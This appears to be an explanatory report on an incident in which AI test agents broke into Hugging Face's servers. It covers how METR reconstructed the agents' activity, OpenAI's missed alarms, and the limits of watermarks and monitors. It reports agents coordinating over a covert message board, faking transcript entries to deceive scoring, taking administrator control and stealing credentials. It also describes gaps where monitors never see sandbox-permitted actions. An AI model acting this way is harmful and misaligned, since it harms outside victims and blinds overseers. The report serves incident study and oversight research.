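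The researchers traced messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them, and so reconstructed how a few agents assigned work to hundreds of others and how most of the active agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July. They also used the board to estimate how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

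Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked, reset and erased recent activity. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some agents had communicated elsewhere, though probably not much.

Establishing whether the records were true was harder. Agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, in an attempt to deceive the test's scoring program. At least 96 transcripts contain such false entries. METR found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. However, METR found altered output in the transcripts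 that OpenAI had supplied as unredacted. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs or different kinds of tampering.

The message board may also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since agents had administrator rights over the server by 19 July. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely because it saw no agent succeed in deleting a message, but it had no transcripts from that later period.

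The researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

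### Alarms before the attack

OpenAI's monitors had detected part of the problem two weeks earlier. On 27 June, a security tool flagged something scanning the research network for open connections. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the server failed on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

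The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July. Auto-review was not running during the tests. OpenAI later applied it to some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

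These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the new system raises. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the tests. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

For some actions, even a fast alert comes too late. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious data file to Hugging Face at 04:35 and posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 29 minutes later, at 05:04. Only a monitor that blocked the upload, or an alert about earlier activity, could have prevented the theft.

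### Matching two companies' records

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack through account and server records. Hugging Face had announced a security incident on 16 July without publicly attributing it to OpenAI. While investigating its own alert, OpenAI found an account on another company's storage service where its agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials.

On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own incident. While investigating, Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

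The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public websites, where other attackers could have found them too. The server name and storage account made a coincidence very unlikely. Neither company could have established the connection from its own records.

OpenAI was tracing its own test agents in this case. A provider could trace a customer's agent in a similar way, by comparing a victim's records with its own logs of tool calls. That would identify the account that generated the calls, but not necessarily the person responsible.

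### What a watermark could have added

A watermark would have helped little in matching the two companies' records. A credential is a long random string, and a server name or storage account identifies one particular place, so exact matches on these details are much stronger evidence than a slight statistical preference for certain words.

A watermark might have given Hugging Face a lead a few days earlier. The agents had run a Python program on its servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. If the program was long enough and the model had watermarked it, OpenAI's detector might have recognised it. Hugging Face would first have had to suspect OpenAI and get access to the detector. A positive result would have suggested that an OpenAI model wrote the program, but not that the agents came from OpenAI's own tests.

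METR was investigating which agent had done what. About 95% of the agents ran on the same research model, so a watermark with one key for the whole model could not have told those agents apart. Nian and colleagues propose a separate key for each agent. That might have helped with long files, but probably not with many of the messages, which were short enough to serve as folder names.

A watermark also would not have exposed the false entries in the transcripts. The model had written the commands in them, so any watermark would have been genuine, even though the machine had run something else. An outside log of the programs that actually ran, like the one Dai and colleagues kept, could have revealed the difference if the agents had no control over the log.

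### How far outsiders can check a monitor

Investigators can test a monitor's findings only if they can see its alerts and the agents' actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. Some systems review activity afterwards, and others restrict agents or block their actions. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

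They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the report. They could judge Anthropic's account of its monitors, but they could not run their own tests or search the logs for missed incidents. Anthropic could also veto the review or remove parts of it, although it removed nothing. At OpenAI, METR had the agents' transcripts and could find false entries itself.

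Anthropic has since given METR more access. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review covers AI systems that speed up AI research, so it doesn't establish how well Anthropic's monitors work.

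### Actions a monitor never sees

A monitor can judge only the actions that pass through it. Auto-review doesn't examine anything that the sandbox already permits, which in OpenAI's sample was 93% of actions. That makes it faster and cheaper, but it depends on the sandbox being safe. In the Hugging Face incident, agents could write to their message board with only the permissions they needed to install software. A reviewer that examined only requests for extra permission might never have checked those messages. An attacker who runs an open model can also leave out the monitor, just as they can leave out a watermark.

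A monitor also leaves no mark in the output. If a stranger finds a suspicious script on a server, the script doesn't show whether a monitor approved it, raised an alarm or never saw it. The operator may have a record of the decision, but the stranger would have to know which operator to ask. Hugging Face was in this position in July. OpenAI had received its first alert on 27 June, but Hugging Face learned of the connection only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.
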